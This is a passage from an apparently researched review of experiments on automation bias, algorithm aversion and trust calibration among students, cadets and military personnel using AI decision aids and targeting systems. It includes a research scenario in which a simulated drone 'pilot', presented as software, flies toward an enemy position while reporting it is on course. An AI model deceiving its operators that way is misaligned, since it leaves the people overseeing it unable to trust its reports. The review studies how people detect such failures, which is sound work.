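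The early failure also reduced the students' trust in the aid. Their ratings recovered slowly as the aid worked correctly, but never reached those of students who had seen no failure. Because the aid was highly reliable, some of this loss of trust may have been unwarranted. The researchers did not report whether these students rejected more correct diagnoses, so it is unclear whether the failure improved their judgement or only made them more careful.

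A long run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to follow a wrong one, contrary to what the researchers expected. Five correct diagnoses seem to have been enough for some students to stop checking properly. An instructor who demonstrates new software on a few easy cases could therefore create over-reliance within the first hour.

### Checking without noticing

Some people follow wrong advice even after opening all the evidence against it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, an experiment with 56 engineering students, some of whom worked without an aid. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 students followed it. Seven of them had skipped a necessary check, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to check it.

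Students who caught the aid's error spent much longer than usual on readings that contradicted its diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than they did when the aid was right. So the students who missed it seem to have kept clicking through the checks they had learned without taking in the results. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

To test that explanation, the researchers stopped the 88-student experiment right after each student's final decision and asked the student what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked everything. Four had checked everything but seemed to have little or no awareness of what they had seen. The remaining student apparently knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

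These causes call for different training. Someone who skips checks needs to learn which ones matter and make time for them. Someone who knowingly discounts the evidence needs practice in weighing it against the software's answer. Someone who already does every check but without paying attention may gain little from checking more. Such inattention might explain why Skitka's order to verify every directive had so little effect, although Skitka did not record where the students looked.

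An instructor who only checks whether an analyst opened a second image would miss this problem. Asking the analyst to describe what the second image shows, before accepting or rejecting the label, would at least reveal it. The Berlin researchers asked such questions after the decision to measure awareness, and only another experiment could show whether asking them beforehand improves decisions.

### Training drone teams

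The Berlin students worked alone, but military operators usually have to coordinate with other people as well as the software. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 30 teams that flew a simulated drone and photographed ground targets. Each team had a human navigator, a human photographer and a pilot that the participants believed was software. The pilot was actually a member of the research team in another room, who followed a script with a deliberately limited vocabulary.

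To photograph a target, the navigator had to tell the pilot about it and about any limits on speed and altitude. The pilot and photographer then had to agree on flight and camera settings, and the photographer had to confirm when the picture was good. The researchers divided the teams equally among three kinds of training, each with half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission:

- Control training covered the basic task.
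- Coordination training encouraged people to share information early. During practice, the pilot also set an example by sending or requesting information after 20 seconds, instead of 60.
- Calibration training presented the pilot as software "still in development" that made mistakes and required persistence. During practice, the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher told the team to send the message again.

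The teams then flew five missions, with failures from the second onwards. The pilot misunderstood messages, flew at the wrong speed and altitude for a target, and in a simulated cyberattack headed for an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. There were also equipment failures, such as blank screens or a broken communication link.

Teams that received coordination training overcame more of the pilot's mistakes than control teams did and photographed targets more efficiently, but the training made no detectable difference to equipment failures. Calibration training did not significantly improve performance on any of these measures. The researchers had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with the pilot's mistakes.

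Johnson and colleagues had reasoned that teams would overcome the pilot's mistakes by noticing them and persisting. Teams in the habit of exchanging information early may have had more chances to notice that the pilot was wrong. The failure in the calibration course was also mild. Practice in resending a message to a slow pilot might have helped teams persist with one that did not understand, but it did little to prepare them for one that gave false reports about where it was going. If the Berlin finding holds for teams, a calibration course with more varied and realistic failures might have worked better.

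Calibration training appeared to affect trust. After the last mission, teams that had received it agreed more strongly with the statement "I trusted the pilot" than the other teams. The evidence is thin, because the groups did not differ significantly on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill.

It is also unclear whether steadier trust was a good result. By the end, the pilot had repeatedly misunderstood the team and had once deceived it, which would justify some loss of trust. The trained teams may have expected such failures from the start and so had no reason to change their minds, or they may have become too forgiving. Nothing in their performance suggests that the steadier trust helped them.

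Coordination training had a statistically significant advantage over control training in photographing targets, but not over calibration training. With only ten teams in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from calibration training. The clearest practical result is that operators can improve by practising how they communicate, even if the training doesn't change their trust.

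### Telling operators which system is unreliable

Another way to train operators is to tell them how reliable each system is and then let them see their results. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, reports a test of this with 161 students, done for the US Air Force. Each student supervised four simulated drones that flew themselves to targets. Software labelled each target as enemy or friendly, and the student could either look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking.

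For some students, one drone's labels were right only 70 percent of the time, while the other three drones' labels were always right. If the drones reported equally often, their average accuracy was 92.5 percent. A student who applied that average to every drone would trust the unreliable one too much and the other three too little. Students who received no information about reliability came close to doing this, giving all four drones similar trust ratings and checking them about equally often.

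Other students learned each drone's accuracy in advance and got feedback after each response. Their trust matched the drones' reliability much better, but they identified targets only slightly more accurately. An operator who knows that a label is doubtful still has to recognise an enemy vehicle from a brief look at a photograph, which is a separate skill.

The Berlin students had no trouble distinguishing the aid's alarms from its diagnoses, although the same software produced both. Shaw's students seem to have found it harder to distinguish four drones that looked and worked alike. Shaw suggests repeating the experiment with drones of different types. If the drones' similarity explains this difficulty, operators of identical drones need to know which one is faulty, because a general warning may reduce their trust in the whole fleet.

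The students received both a briefing and continuous feedback, so the experiment cannot show which of the two changed their trust. This matters because a course can include the briefing, but immediate feedback is rarely available in combat, where a unit may never learn whether the software identified a target correctly.

### Separating training from changes to the interface

Armed forces can also try to reduce over-reliance by changing what operators see on the screen. These changes reach every operator, including new arrivals, but they apply only to the system that was changed, and a later software release may remove them. Training stays with the operator, at least in principle, and could carry over to other systems. Evidence that display changes reduce over-reliance therefore does not show that training does, or the reverse.

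Skitka's experiment with 144 students tested both an explanation of automation bias and a prompt, the word "Verify", which half of the students saw next to every directive. The explanation reduced commission errors, but the prompt had no effect on either omission or commission errors. Buçinca and colleagues had more success with designs such as requiring people to make a decision before they see the AI's answer, perhaps because people can't skip a required step the way they can ignore a word on a screen.

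A developer can also change how much the software recommends. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. One aid showed only where the ice was, while another also recommended what to do. Pilots with either aid made more correct decisions than pilots without one when the information was right, but worse decisions when it was wrong, especially if the aid recommended actions. Some pilots followed the advice even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that it was wrong.

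The 56-student Berlin experiment did not show the same pattern. Some students had an aid that only diagnosed the fault, some had one that also recommended a repair, and others had one that carried out the repair once they agreed. Wrong diagnoses misled students in all three groups, and the degree of automation made no clear difference to how many were misled. However, students whose aid carried out the repairs did not improve at controlling the system by hand, while those with the other aids did. Less directive software may help operators take over when it fails, even if it does not make them more likely to notice the failure.

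Interface changes can also target under-reliance. *Black Box Warfare*, a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, found that adding explanations to a targeting system reduced algorithm aversion, according to its abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Because this result concerns the software's design, it is not evidence for or against the claim that a course can reduce automation bias.

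### From students to soldiers

The participants in the training experiments were nearly all students. They were rested and safe, and a mistake could only lower their scores. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, argues in the Modern War Institute essay that civilian results may not carry over to soldiers who are exhausted, in danger and without reliable communications. Hay wants the Army to run its own experiments at its combat training centres, where it could vary fatigue, stress and the pace of operations. The researchers could also compare ways of presenting the software's output, such as confidence scores, ranked lists and colour codes.

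Combat conditions could make training less or more valuable. Fatigue might make a soldier forget a lesson that a rested student remembers. If an explanation works by prompting people to check, it may achieve little when there is no time to check. But soldiers have a much stronger reason than students to take the lesson seriously, and they can practise for longer than a few hours.

How long the benefits last is even less certain. Skitka's students had a five-minute practice session between their instruction and the test. The Berlin experiment on missed alarms trained and tested participants on the same day, and Johnson's teams completed everything in about seven hours. An air defence crew might go months between a course and its first serious software failure. In the 88-student experiment, a small difference remained after two hours, which is a reason to measure the effect again later rather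 than assume it lasts.

The technology was also simpler than a modern targeting system. In the Berlin simulation, every fault had specific symptoms, so a trained person could usually establish whether the aid was right. Skitka's gauges never gave a false reading. An analyst checking a learned classifier may have only a second blurred image and an old intelligence report to check it against. An analyst who had experienced failures in training would still have a reason to check, but could less often establish whether the classifier was right.

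Instructors would also find it harder to stage failures with a learned system. The researchers could program their aids to fail on a chosen fault, with known symptoms. Instructors may not know in advance which inputs will cause a learned system to make errors. They could build exercises from errors the system has already made, but they would need to know the right answers, and trainees would see only the kinds of failure that someone had already noticed.

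Small samples make all the estimates rough. The 18 percent of students who missed the first silent failure after exposure were probably two people out of 11, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 percent. The true benefit could therefore be much smaller or larger than the measured one.

An army that wanted a more precise answer would need to test many more people. Suppose 20 percent of operators normally follow a system's first wrong recommendation, and a course cuts this to 10 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 200 operators in each group. They could not test fewer operators repeatedly instead, because a person can experience a first failure only once. They would also have to count how often each group rejected correct recommendations. Otherwise a course that taught operators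 to distrust everything would appear the most successful.

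## Experiments with soldiers and cadets advised by AI

Few experiments have tested how soldiers or cadets respond to advice from AI. One compared West Point cadets with young civilians from an earlier experiment on the general public. Another had Israeli military personnel use a replica of a targeting system, and a third showed Australian cadets video clips with AI labels. The military participants deferred to AI less than many critics fear. It is much less clear that training was the reason, because none of the researchers assigned people to different training.

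### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. Polling firms recruited about 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to look at the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.

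They then had to identify ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or completely hidden. After most answers, a "team member" recommended an identification, and the participant could keep or change the original answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was correct.

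Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall with knowledge of it. People who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, those who knew a little would overestimate their understanding and rely on it too much, and those who knew a lot would rely on it about as much as they should. To test this, they scored each person's background in AI using quiz questions, programming experience, use of AI products, and exposure to the subject in the news or elsewhere.

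The results roughly matched expectations. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after 20 percent of the AI's recommendations. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with middling scores and fell to 16 percent among those with the highest scores. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points, and slightly more often when the researchers described the AI as well tested.

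Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. The rise from 20 to 25 percent may therefore include people who used the advice to correct a mistake, people who were misled by it, or both. An instructor could read the result as a warning that short introductory courses might turn people who distrust AI into people who trust it too much, but it does not by itself show this.

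The upper end of the curve is also based on few people. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The researchers measured AI knowledge but did not teach it, so a course might not move people along the curve.

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that people who do this job for a military would probably perform no differently, but their next experiment gave them reason to doubt that.

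### West Point cadets and young civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a few bonus points. They compared the cadets with the 702 respondents to the 2022 nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

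The main analysis covers the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. The researchers counted switching to the AI's wrong answer as automation bias, and not following its correct answer as algorithm aversion.

| | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77 percent | 52 percent |
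| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9 percent) | 143 (9.0 percent) |
| Did not follow the AI's correct answer | 229 (44.4 percent) | 718 (45.1 percent) |

The researchers conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and about equally prone to algorithm aversion. They infer that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. Given what they measure, the percentages support the first conclusion but not the second.

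### What the percentages measure

The 3.9 percent is 20 errors out of all 516 trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Each cadet saw five easier aircraft, and an AI gave advice in four of the nine equally likely conditions, so the 236 cadets should have produced about 524 trials with right or wrong AI advice, close to the 516 in the table. The AI was wrong in about half of those, or 258. Twenty errors in 258 trials puts the chance that a cadet would follow wrong advice at about 8 percent. The same calculation for the civilians gives 18 percent.

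A regression in the same paper, limited to trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI, confirms this. It estimates that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time, still less than half the civilians' rate of 18.2 percent. For a commander estimating how often such cadets would follow a wrong label, about one in 12 is therefore a better starting point than one in 26. The cadet estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 20 errors, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

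Even the higher figure leaves out some mistakes. If a cadet's first answer and the AI's advice are both wrong, the cadet has no reason to change the answer, and the researchers record no automation bias. If the cadets' first answers were wrong as often as in practice, then in 100 trials with wrong advice, the AI would confirm about 23 existing mistakes and lead cadets to abandon a correct answer about eight times, leaving about 31 aircraft with the wrong label.

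The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. The cadets' count must include many trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who sensibly kept the answer. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, the cadets "rejected" its correct advice in 229 of them, or 89 percent. The civilians' rate would be 90 percent. But people can reject advice only when it contradicts their own answer. For all 229 trials to be true rejections, the cadets' first answers would have to have been wrong in at least 89 percent of those 258 trials, far worse than guessing.

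The similarity between 44.4 and 45.1 percent is therefore no evidence that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms. It also cannot support the paper's claim that both groups discount good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. To measure aversion, the researchers would have to count only the correct recommendations that contradicted a participant's first answer. They do acknowledge the related weakness that people may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the software.

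### Does training explain the difference?

West Point gives all its cadets some instruction in working with AI, along with their military training. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think this training probably helped, but say they cannot prove it because the cadets and civilians differed in several other ways that might explain the result.

The most important difference between the civilians and the cadets is probably skill at the task. Even with a clear view and unlimited time, the civilians identified only 52 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, and guessing would have given them 50 percent. Many had evidently not learned the task or were not trying. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to accept advice from software that has supposedly been tested extensively. The cadets had learned which features to look for, so they could more often see that the advice was wrong.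 If this is the explanation, lessons in aircraft recognition might prevent as many commission errors as lessons about AI.

The difference between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores. However, five questions with two possible answers each are a poor measure of skill. If every cadet had the same ability, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 23 points. The corresponding figures for the civilians were 22 and 25 points. Because luck accounts for so much of the variation in practice scores, adjusting for them removes only part of the effect of skill.

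Knowledge of AI is a less convincing explanation. The cadets scored higher on AI background, averaging 0.41 compared with 0.25 for the civilians, and the researchers suggest that this put them past the overconfident part of the curve. But if knowing about AI protected the cadets, participants with more AI background should have made fewer errors, and neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice.

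This does not rule out a benefit from AI education. The regression tested whether errors rise or fall steadily with AI background, so it could miss a curve like the one in the nine-country survey. Also, the background score measures general familiarity with AI, not practice in checking its output.

The three years between the surveys also complicate the comparison, because chatbots became widely familiar in that time. The researchers argue that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. But they also attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure since 2022. A civilian group tested in 2025 might have relied on the AI more or less than the original group did, and there is no way to tell which from these data.

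The groups also differed in nationality and sex. The cadets attended West Point, an American academy, and 72 percent were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43 percent were men. West Point selects its students, so the cadets may have been more careful than the average young civilian even before their first lesson. More than half of the invited cadets did not complete the survey.

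The best sign of good calibration is that the cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively (8.5 percent of trials) than when it was supposedly still in testing (4.6 percent). The civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Another table in the paper gives overall rates about twice as high, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact figures. The cadets treated AI and human advisers almost alike.

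This suggests that a briefing on how thoroughly developers have tested a system could influence how much young officers rely on it. The researchers made the two kinds of adviser right equally often, so cadets gained nothing by giving more weight to the "tested" one, and the experiment could not show whether such a briefing would improve their decisions.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

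Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky asked whether military personnel treat a recommendation differently when it comes from AI rather than a person. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), they rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assess intelligence from either AI or human analysts about a target.

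*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that the participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The gap was especially large when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians and civilian property), but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

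This is good evidence against the idea that military personnel defer to a recommendation because a computer produced it. It is weaker evidence against rubber-stamping, in which people approve nearly everything they receive. If personnel approved 90 percent of the strikes that officers proposed and 80 percent of those that software proposed, the comparison would show algorithm aversion, even though personnel approved most of the software's proposals.

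The comparison also does not show whether the participants' caution was justified. Declining a strike that the software proposes is under-reliance only if the software is at least as good as the officers. If it makes more mistakes than they do, or if nobody has tested it, extra caution about a strike that could kill many civilians is sensible.

According to a reader's summary of the paper in a comment at Schneier on Security, both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the second added three points of source data about each target. If that is right, the finding about the added information comes from comparing the two experiments, and other differences between them could have contributed to it.

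Showing the source data may have helped participants judge the targets, or it may only have made the software's proposals more persuasive. Romeo and Conti's review includes several experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. To find out which happened here, researchers would have to include targets they know are wrong and count how many participants approve them with and without the source data.

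Even so, the finding suggests that a course could teach operators to ask what evidence supports a recommendation. This might reduce some of their unwarranted distrust while keeping them alert to recommendations with weak evidence. It would work only with software that can show its sources, and nobody has yet tested such a lesson on military personnel.

The same reader notes that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. A lesson about automation bias would probably do little to reduce those influences.

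### Australian cadets and labels on a video

The Australian experiment comes closest to the work of a soldier at a weapon. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 cadets from the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each cadet played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote weapon, operated from a shelter 500 metres away. The cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each, moved a crosshair with a mouse, and clicked to shoot.

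In half of the scenarios, a stranger carrying a rifle or a camera came out of a cabin and approached a member of the patrol. In the other half, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels like those that object-recognition software adds to a video feed, and the researchers made some of these labels incorrect. The cadets' orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, so shooting was correct in some scenarios and wrong in others.

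The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the cadets decided correctly. In the cabin clips, the object the person was holding made a large difference. In the other clips, the cadets decided correctly more often when the person was a man.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted what they saw, but their judgment may often have been wrong. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, the cadets decided correctly in about 93 percent of the clearer cabin clips with a rifle but in only about 29 percent of those with a camera, so they would have shot most of the people carrying cameras. A correct label had the most room to improve decisions in those camera clips, yet it made no detectable difference.

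Before the experiment, Dobos and colleagues warned every cadet that the labels could be wrong. They think the warning may have led some cadets to ignore the labels completely, but they cannot confirm this because there was no unwarned group for comparison. The wrong labels did not mislead the cadets, but soldiers who respond to a warning by ignoring correct labels as well have not learned when to rely on the software.

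The experiment was also too small to show that labels have no effect. In the clearer cabin clips, the 95 percent confidence interval is consistent with a correct label raising a cadet's chance of a correct decision from 50 percent to about 60 percent, or lowering it to about 40 percent. In the clips with a gun or a phone, the cadets averaged about 95 percent correct, so even a perfect label could have improved their decisions only slightly.

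### Why critics still fear rubber-stamping

At a September 2026 hearing covered by Military Times, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) includes the account of an Israeli intelligence officer who described spending about 20 seconds on each proposed target and adding nothing but a "stamp of approval". Israel disputes the investigation that published this account. The experiments contradict these fears less directly than they seem to, because they left out most of the conditions that worry critics.

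One such condition is workload. The participants only had to judge one aircraft, target or clip at a time. In the experiments that Lee and See reviewed, people missed far more of a system's failures when they had other work to do. A targeting officer may be answering messages, following a battle and reviewing proposals at once.

The experiment was also short. The aircraft task put participants under pressure, with seven or ten seconds for each identification, but the cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey. Concentrating for that long is far easier than concentrating for a 12-hour shift, and operators may give the hundredth proposal of the day less attention than the tenth.

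The aircraft task also gave participants a protection from automation bias that many real systems lack. They had to answer before they saw the AI's answer, and the researchers reminded them of their own answer before their final choice. Deciding first was one of the safeguards that worked in Buçinca and colleagues' study. An analyst whose image opens with the AI's marks already on it has no such protection, so the cadets' error rate of about 8 percent might be higher with that kind of display.

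In the easier aircraft rounds and the Australian clips, participants could also check the evidence by looking at a wing or at the object in a person's hand. An officer reviewing a name that software has drawn from phone records and social connections has nothing comparable to look at. Lyell and Coiera linked automation bias to answers that are hard to verify, which is consistent with participants changing their answers more often in the harder aircraft rounds. The Israeli experiments fit this pattern less well, because aversion was greater when participants had less information. Perhaps people who cannot check a recommendation reject it when they have time and are under no pressure to act, but accept it when they have no time to check and are not allowed to wait.

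Warnings may explain part of the Australian result, and some of the aircraft advisers came with a statement that they were still in testing. But warnings cannot be the whole explanation, because Skitka's students also knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong directives. A warning may work better when acting on it takes little effort. Skitka's students had to look away from another task to check the gauges, whereas the Australian cadets were already looking at the person they had to judge.

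Real stakes could make operators either more or less cautious than they were in these experiments. The Israeli personnel were most cautious when collateral damage was high, but refusing a simulated strike had no consequences. In a war, an officer who refuses may let a missile launcher escape, delay an attack or annoy a superior. The cadets in the two shooting and identification tasks also knew that nobody would die if they were wrong, so they had less reason to be careful but also less reason to act.

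Perhaps the largest difference is how long people use a system. In the aircraft task, the AI was right only about half the time, so participants saw no run of successes that could lead them to stop checking. Users of a fielded system that is right 95 percent of the time would see such runs every day. An officer could therefore distrust the software in the first week, as the Israeli personnel did, and approve its proposals almost automatically six months later.

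These experiments count against the explanation that soldiers rubber-stamp AI advice because they are in awe of computers. They have little bearing on the explanation that overworked people stop checking a system that is usually right. The two explanations call for different training. If soldiers already distrust AI, more warnings about automation bias could make them reject good advice. They may need such warnings less than they need practice in checking the software when they are busy, tired and used to it being right.

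### What a randomised trial of training would need

To find out whether training improves reliance, researchers would have to assign similar people to different courses at random. The compulsory West Point course would be a convenient place to start. One group could take the ordinary curriculum, another could have a lesson on automation bias, and a third could practice with software that fails. Every group should train for the same amount of time, so that extra attention from instructors does not explain the result.

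Another group should practise recognising aircraft without any AI. If its members resisted wrong advice as well as those who had practised with failing software, the benefit would come from knowing the task rather than from seeing the software fail. The existing comparison between cadets and civilians cannot show which it is, and course designers need to know this to decide what trainees should practise.

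The researchers would probably have to assign whole classes, because cadets who train together talk to each other. This increases the number of people they need. About 200 people in each group would be enough to detect a fall in first commission errors from 20 to 10 percent only if the researchers assigned them individually. Members of a class resemble each other more than they resemble other cadets, so each additional classmate adds less information. If classes have 20 cadets and 5 percent of the variation in results lies between classes, the required number rises by this factor:

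1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

Each group would then need about 390 cadets, or roughly 20 classes. The two groups would total about 780 cadets, more than the 529 the West Point researchers invited and over three times the 236 who took part. The trial would have to run for more than one year or include several academies.

The test should resemble the job more closely than the existing experiments do. Participants should work for hours, with a second task to keep them busy and software that is usually right. Some should see the AI's answer first, as many operators do. The software should sometimes fail to flag a target so that the test can measure omission errors, which the aircraft task could not. The researchers should also measure how well participants do without the software, using far more than five questions.

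They would also need to measure very precisely how often people reject correct advice that contradicts their own judgement. Suppose software gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right, and training cuts acceptance of the 50 wrong ones from 20 to 10 percent, preventing five mistakes. If the training also raises rejection of the correct recommendations by just over half a percentage point, it causes five new mistakes, which cancel the benefit.

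Finally, the researchers should test everyone again several months later, ideally after they have joined a unit and used similar software there. Keeping track of them would be difficult, and the results should include people who did badly in the course or dropped out, since leaving them out could make the training look better than it was. *Black Box Warfare* had 2,015 participants, so recruitment on the necessary scale is possible, but a trial of training would need people for a whole course and a later test.

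## Whether questionnaires about trust predict reliance

A proper trial of training would need hundreds of cadets and months of follow-up, whereas a questionnaire takes a few minutes. Before and after a course, an instructor can ask trainees how much they trust a system and report the change. That change is good evidence about the course only if trainees' answers predict how they will use the system's output.

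### What a trust score measures

Researchers have devised more than 30 ways to measure trust in automation, according to a count cited in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023). The best known is a checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Operators rate 12 statements about a particular system, some expressing trust and others distrust, on a scale from 1 to 7. Other questionnaires ask about a person's general tendency to trust automation, known as propensity to trust.

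Two questionnaires about trust in the same system can give different results. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compared Jian's checklist with a scale by Chancey and colleagues and found that scores on the two were only weakly related. The Chancey scale separates how well automation performs, how it works and what it is for. A lesson on how a classifier works might therefore raise trainees' trust scores on one questionnaire but not the other.

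A trust score alone cannot show whether trust is calibrated, because that also depends on how reliable the system is. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, score the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness from 0 to 1 and subtract the second from the first. If the gap exceeds a chosen threshold in either direction, the user trusts the system too much or too little. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and an analyst's trust in a classifier is 0.8. If the classifier is right 90 percent of the time under clear skies, the gap is −0.1 and the analyst's trust is well calibrated. If it is right only 60 percent of the time through cloud, the gap is 0.2 and the analyst trusts it too much.

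An instructor cannot directly compare a score of 5.6 out of 7 on a trust checklist with a system's accuracy, because the score is not a probability. It would be better to ask how many of the system's next ten flags the trainee expects to be correct. The instructor then has to compare the answer with the share of flags that are correct, rather than with overall accuracy. The classifier that examined 1,000 vehicles in an earlier example was 95 percent accurate overall, but only 28 percent of its flags were correct. An operator who expected 70 percent of the flags to be correct would trust them far too much, but would seem too sceptical if the instructor used the 95 percent figure.

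Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this kind of comparison with 418 people in the UK. Each person saw an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions and rated their trust in each assessment and its likely accuracy. Some had first seen examples of how blurring or rotating an image could change the AI's answer. Their ratings of individual cases differed detectably from those of people who saw no examples, but their scores on a 30-item trust questionnaire did not once the researchers had adjusted for other differences between people. A course evaluator who used only the questionnaire would have missed the effect.

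Participants' ratings of trust and expected accuracy for each case were so closely correlated (0.87) that participants hardly seemed to distinguish the two. An instructor therefore loses little by asking about expected accuracy instead of trust, and expected accuracy can be checked. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but the researchers did not tell participants the correct diagnoses, so the result is weak evidence about courses that give feedback.

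### Officers' trust in hypothetical systems

The largest questions about military trust in AI concern systems that do not exist yet, so researchers have asked officers about hypothetical systems. Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 for *AI, trust, and the war room*. Most were between 36 and 55, and the American military will draw its generals and admirals from officers like them.

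Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a product to find out how much each one matters. Each officer read nine scenarios in which the Army used a new AI technology in a large war. The scenarios varied nine features, including the technology's precision, its autonomy and how many civilians died. After each scenario, the officer rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

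| Change in the scenario | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Highest instead of lowest number of civilian casualties | −0.31 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
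| Ground, air or space platform | No significant effect |
| Which other countries use the technology | No significant effect |

One step on the five-point scale equals 0.25, so the highest casualties lowered trust by about one and a quarter steps, while the best precision raised it by less than half a step. When Lushenko repeated a scenario, officers gave the same rating 87 percent of the time.

The size of the casualty effect suggests that the officers were partly rating whether they approved of using the technology. A weapon can work as expected and still kill many civilians. An officer who rates it 2 out of 5 for that reason may still judge its reliability accurately. The precision result is closer to calibration, because trust rose as the stated precision improved. But the officers did not have to act on the technology's output, so the survey cannot show whether they would rely on it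 more when it was more precise.

In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) summarised the survey as showing that service members question the merits of teaming with machines. Yet average trust was above the midpoint, at about 0.65, or 3.6 on the original scale. This average does not describe trust in a real system, because it depends on how many attractive and unattractive features the researcher includes. Lushenko also argued that the results contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. The results show that officers do not express uncritical trust, but people who express doubts can still defer when they are busy.

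Other surveys of officers have found similar attitudes. In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) tested the assumption that cadets will readily trust AI. Lushenko writes that the cadets distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, and did not want to hand decisions over entirely to machines. Miron and colleagues found that the attitudes of senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College depended on much the same considerations as the Americans' did. Designers and commanders can learn from these surveys which features will meet resistance, but instructors can learn little from them about who will accept a wrong label.

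### Soldiers with armed drones and robots

The Pentagon founded the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023 to develop better measures of trust. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe a study of 114 soldiers at six events by an Army laboratory working for the Center. They thought existing questionnaires missed what matters in battle, so they wrote questions comparing AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as providing covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties.

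Ten experienced soldiers attended live demonstrations of four drone systems over two days. They assembled and took apart the equipment, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures, then completed a trust questionnaire after each demonstration. Their answers could show how a failure affects trust, but not whether trust predicts reliance, because soldiers watching a demonstration do not have to decide whether to use the drone's output.

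Another 26 soldiers used an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot in a virtual environment. This time the researchers also measured performance and reliance, so they could compare the trust soldiers reported with what they did. In 2025 they were still analysing the data and had not reported whether the two were related.

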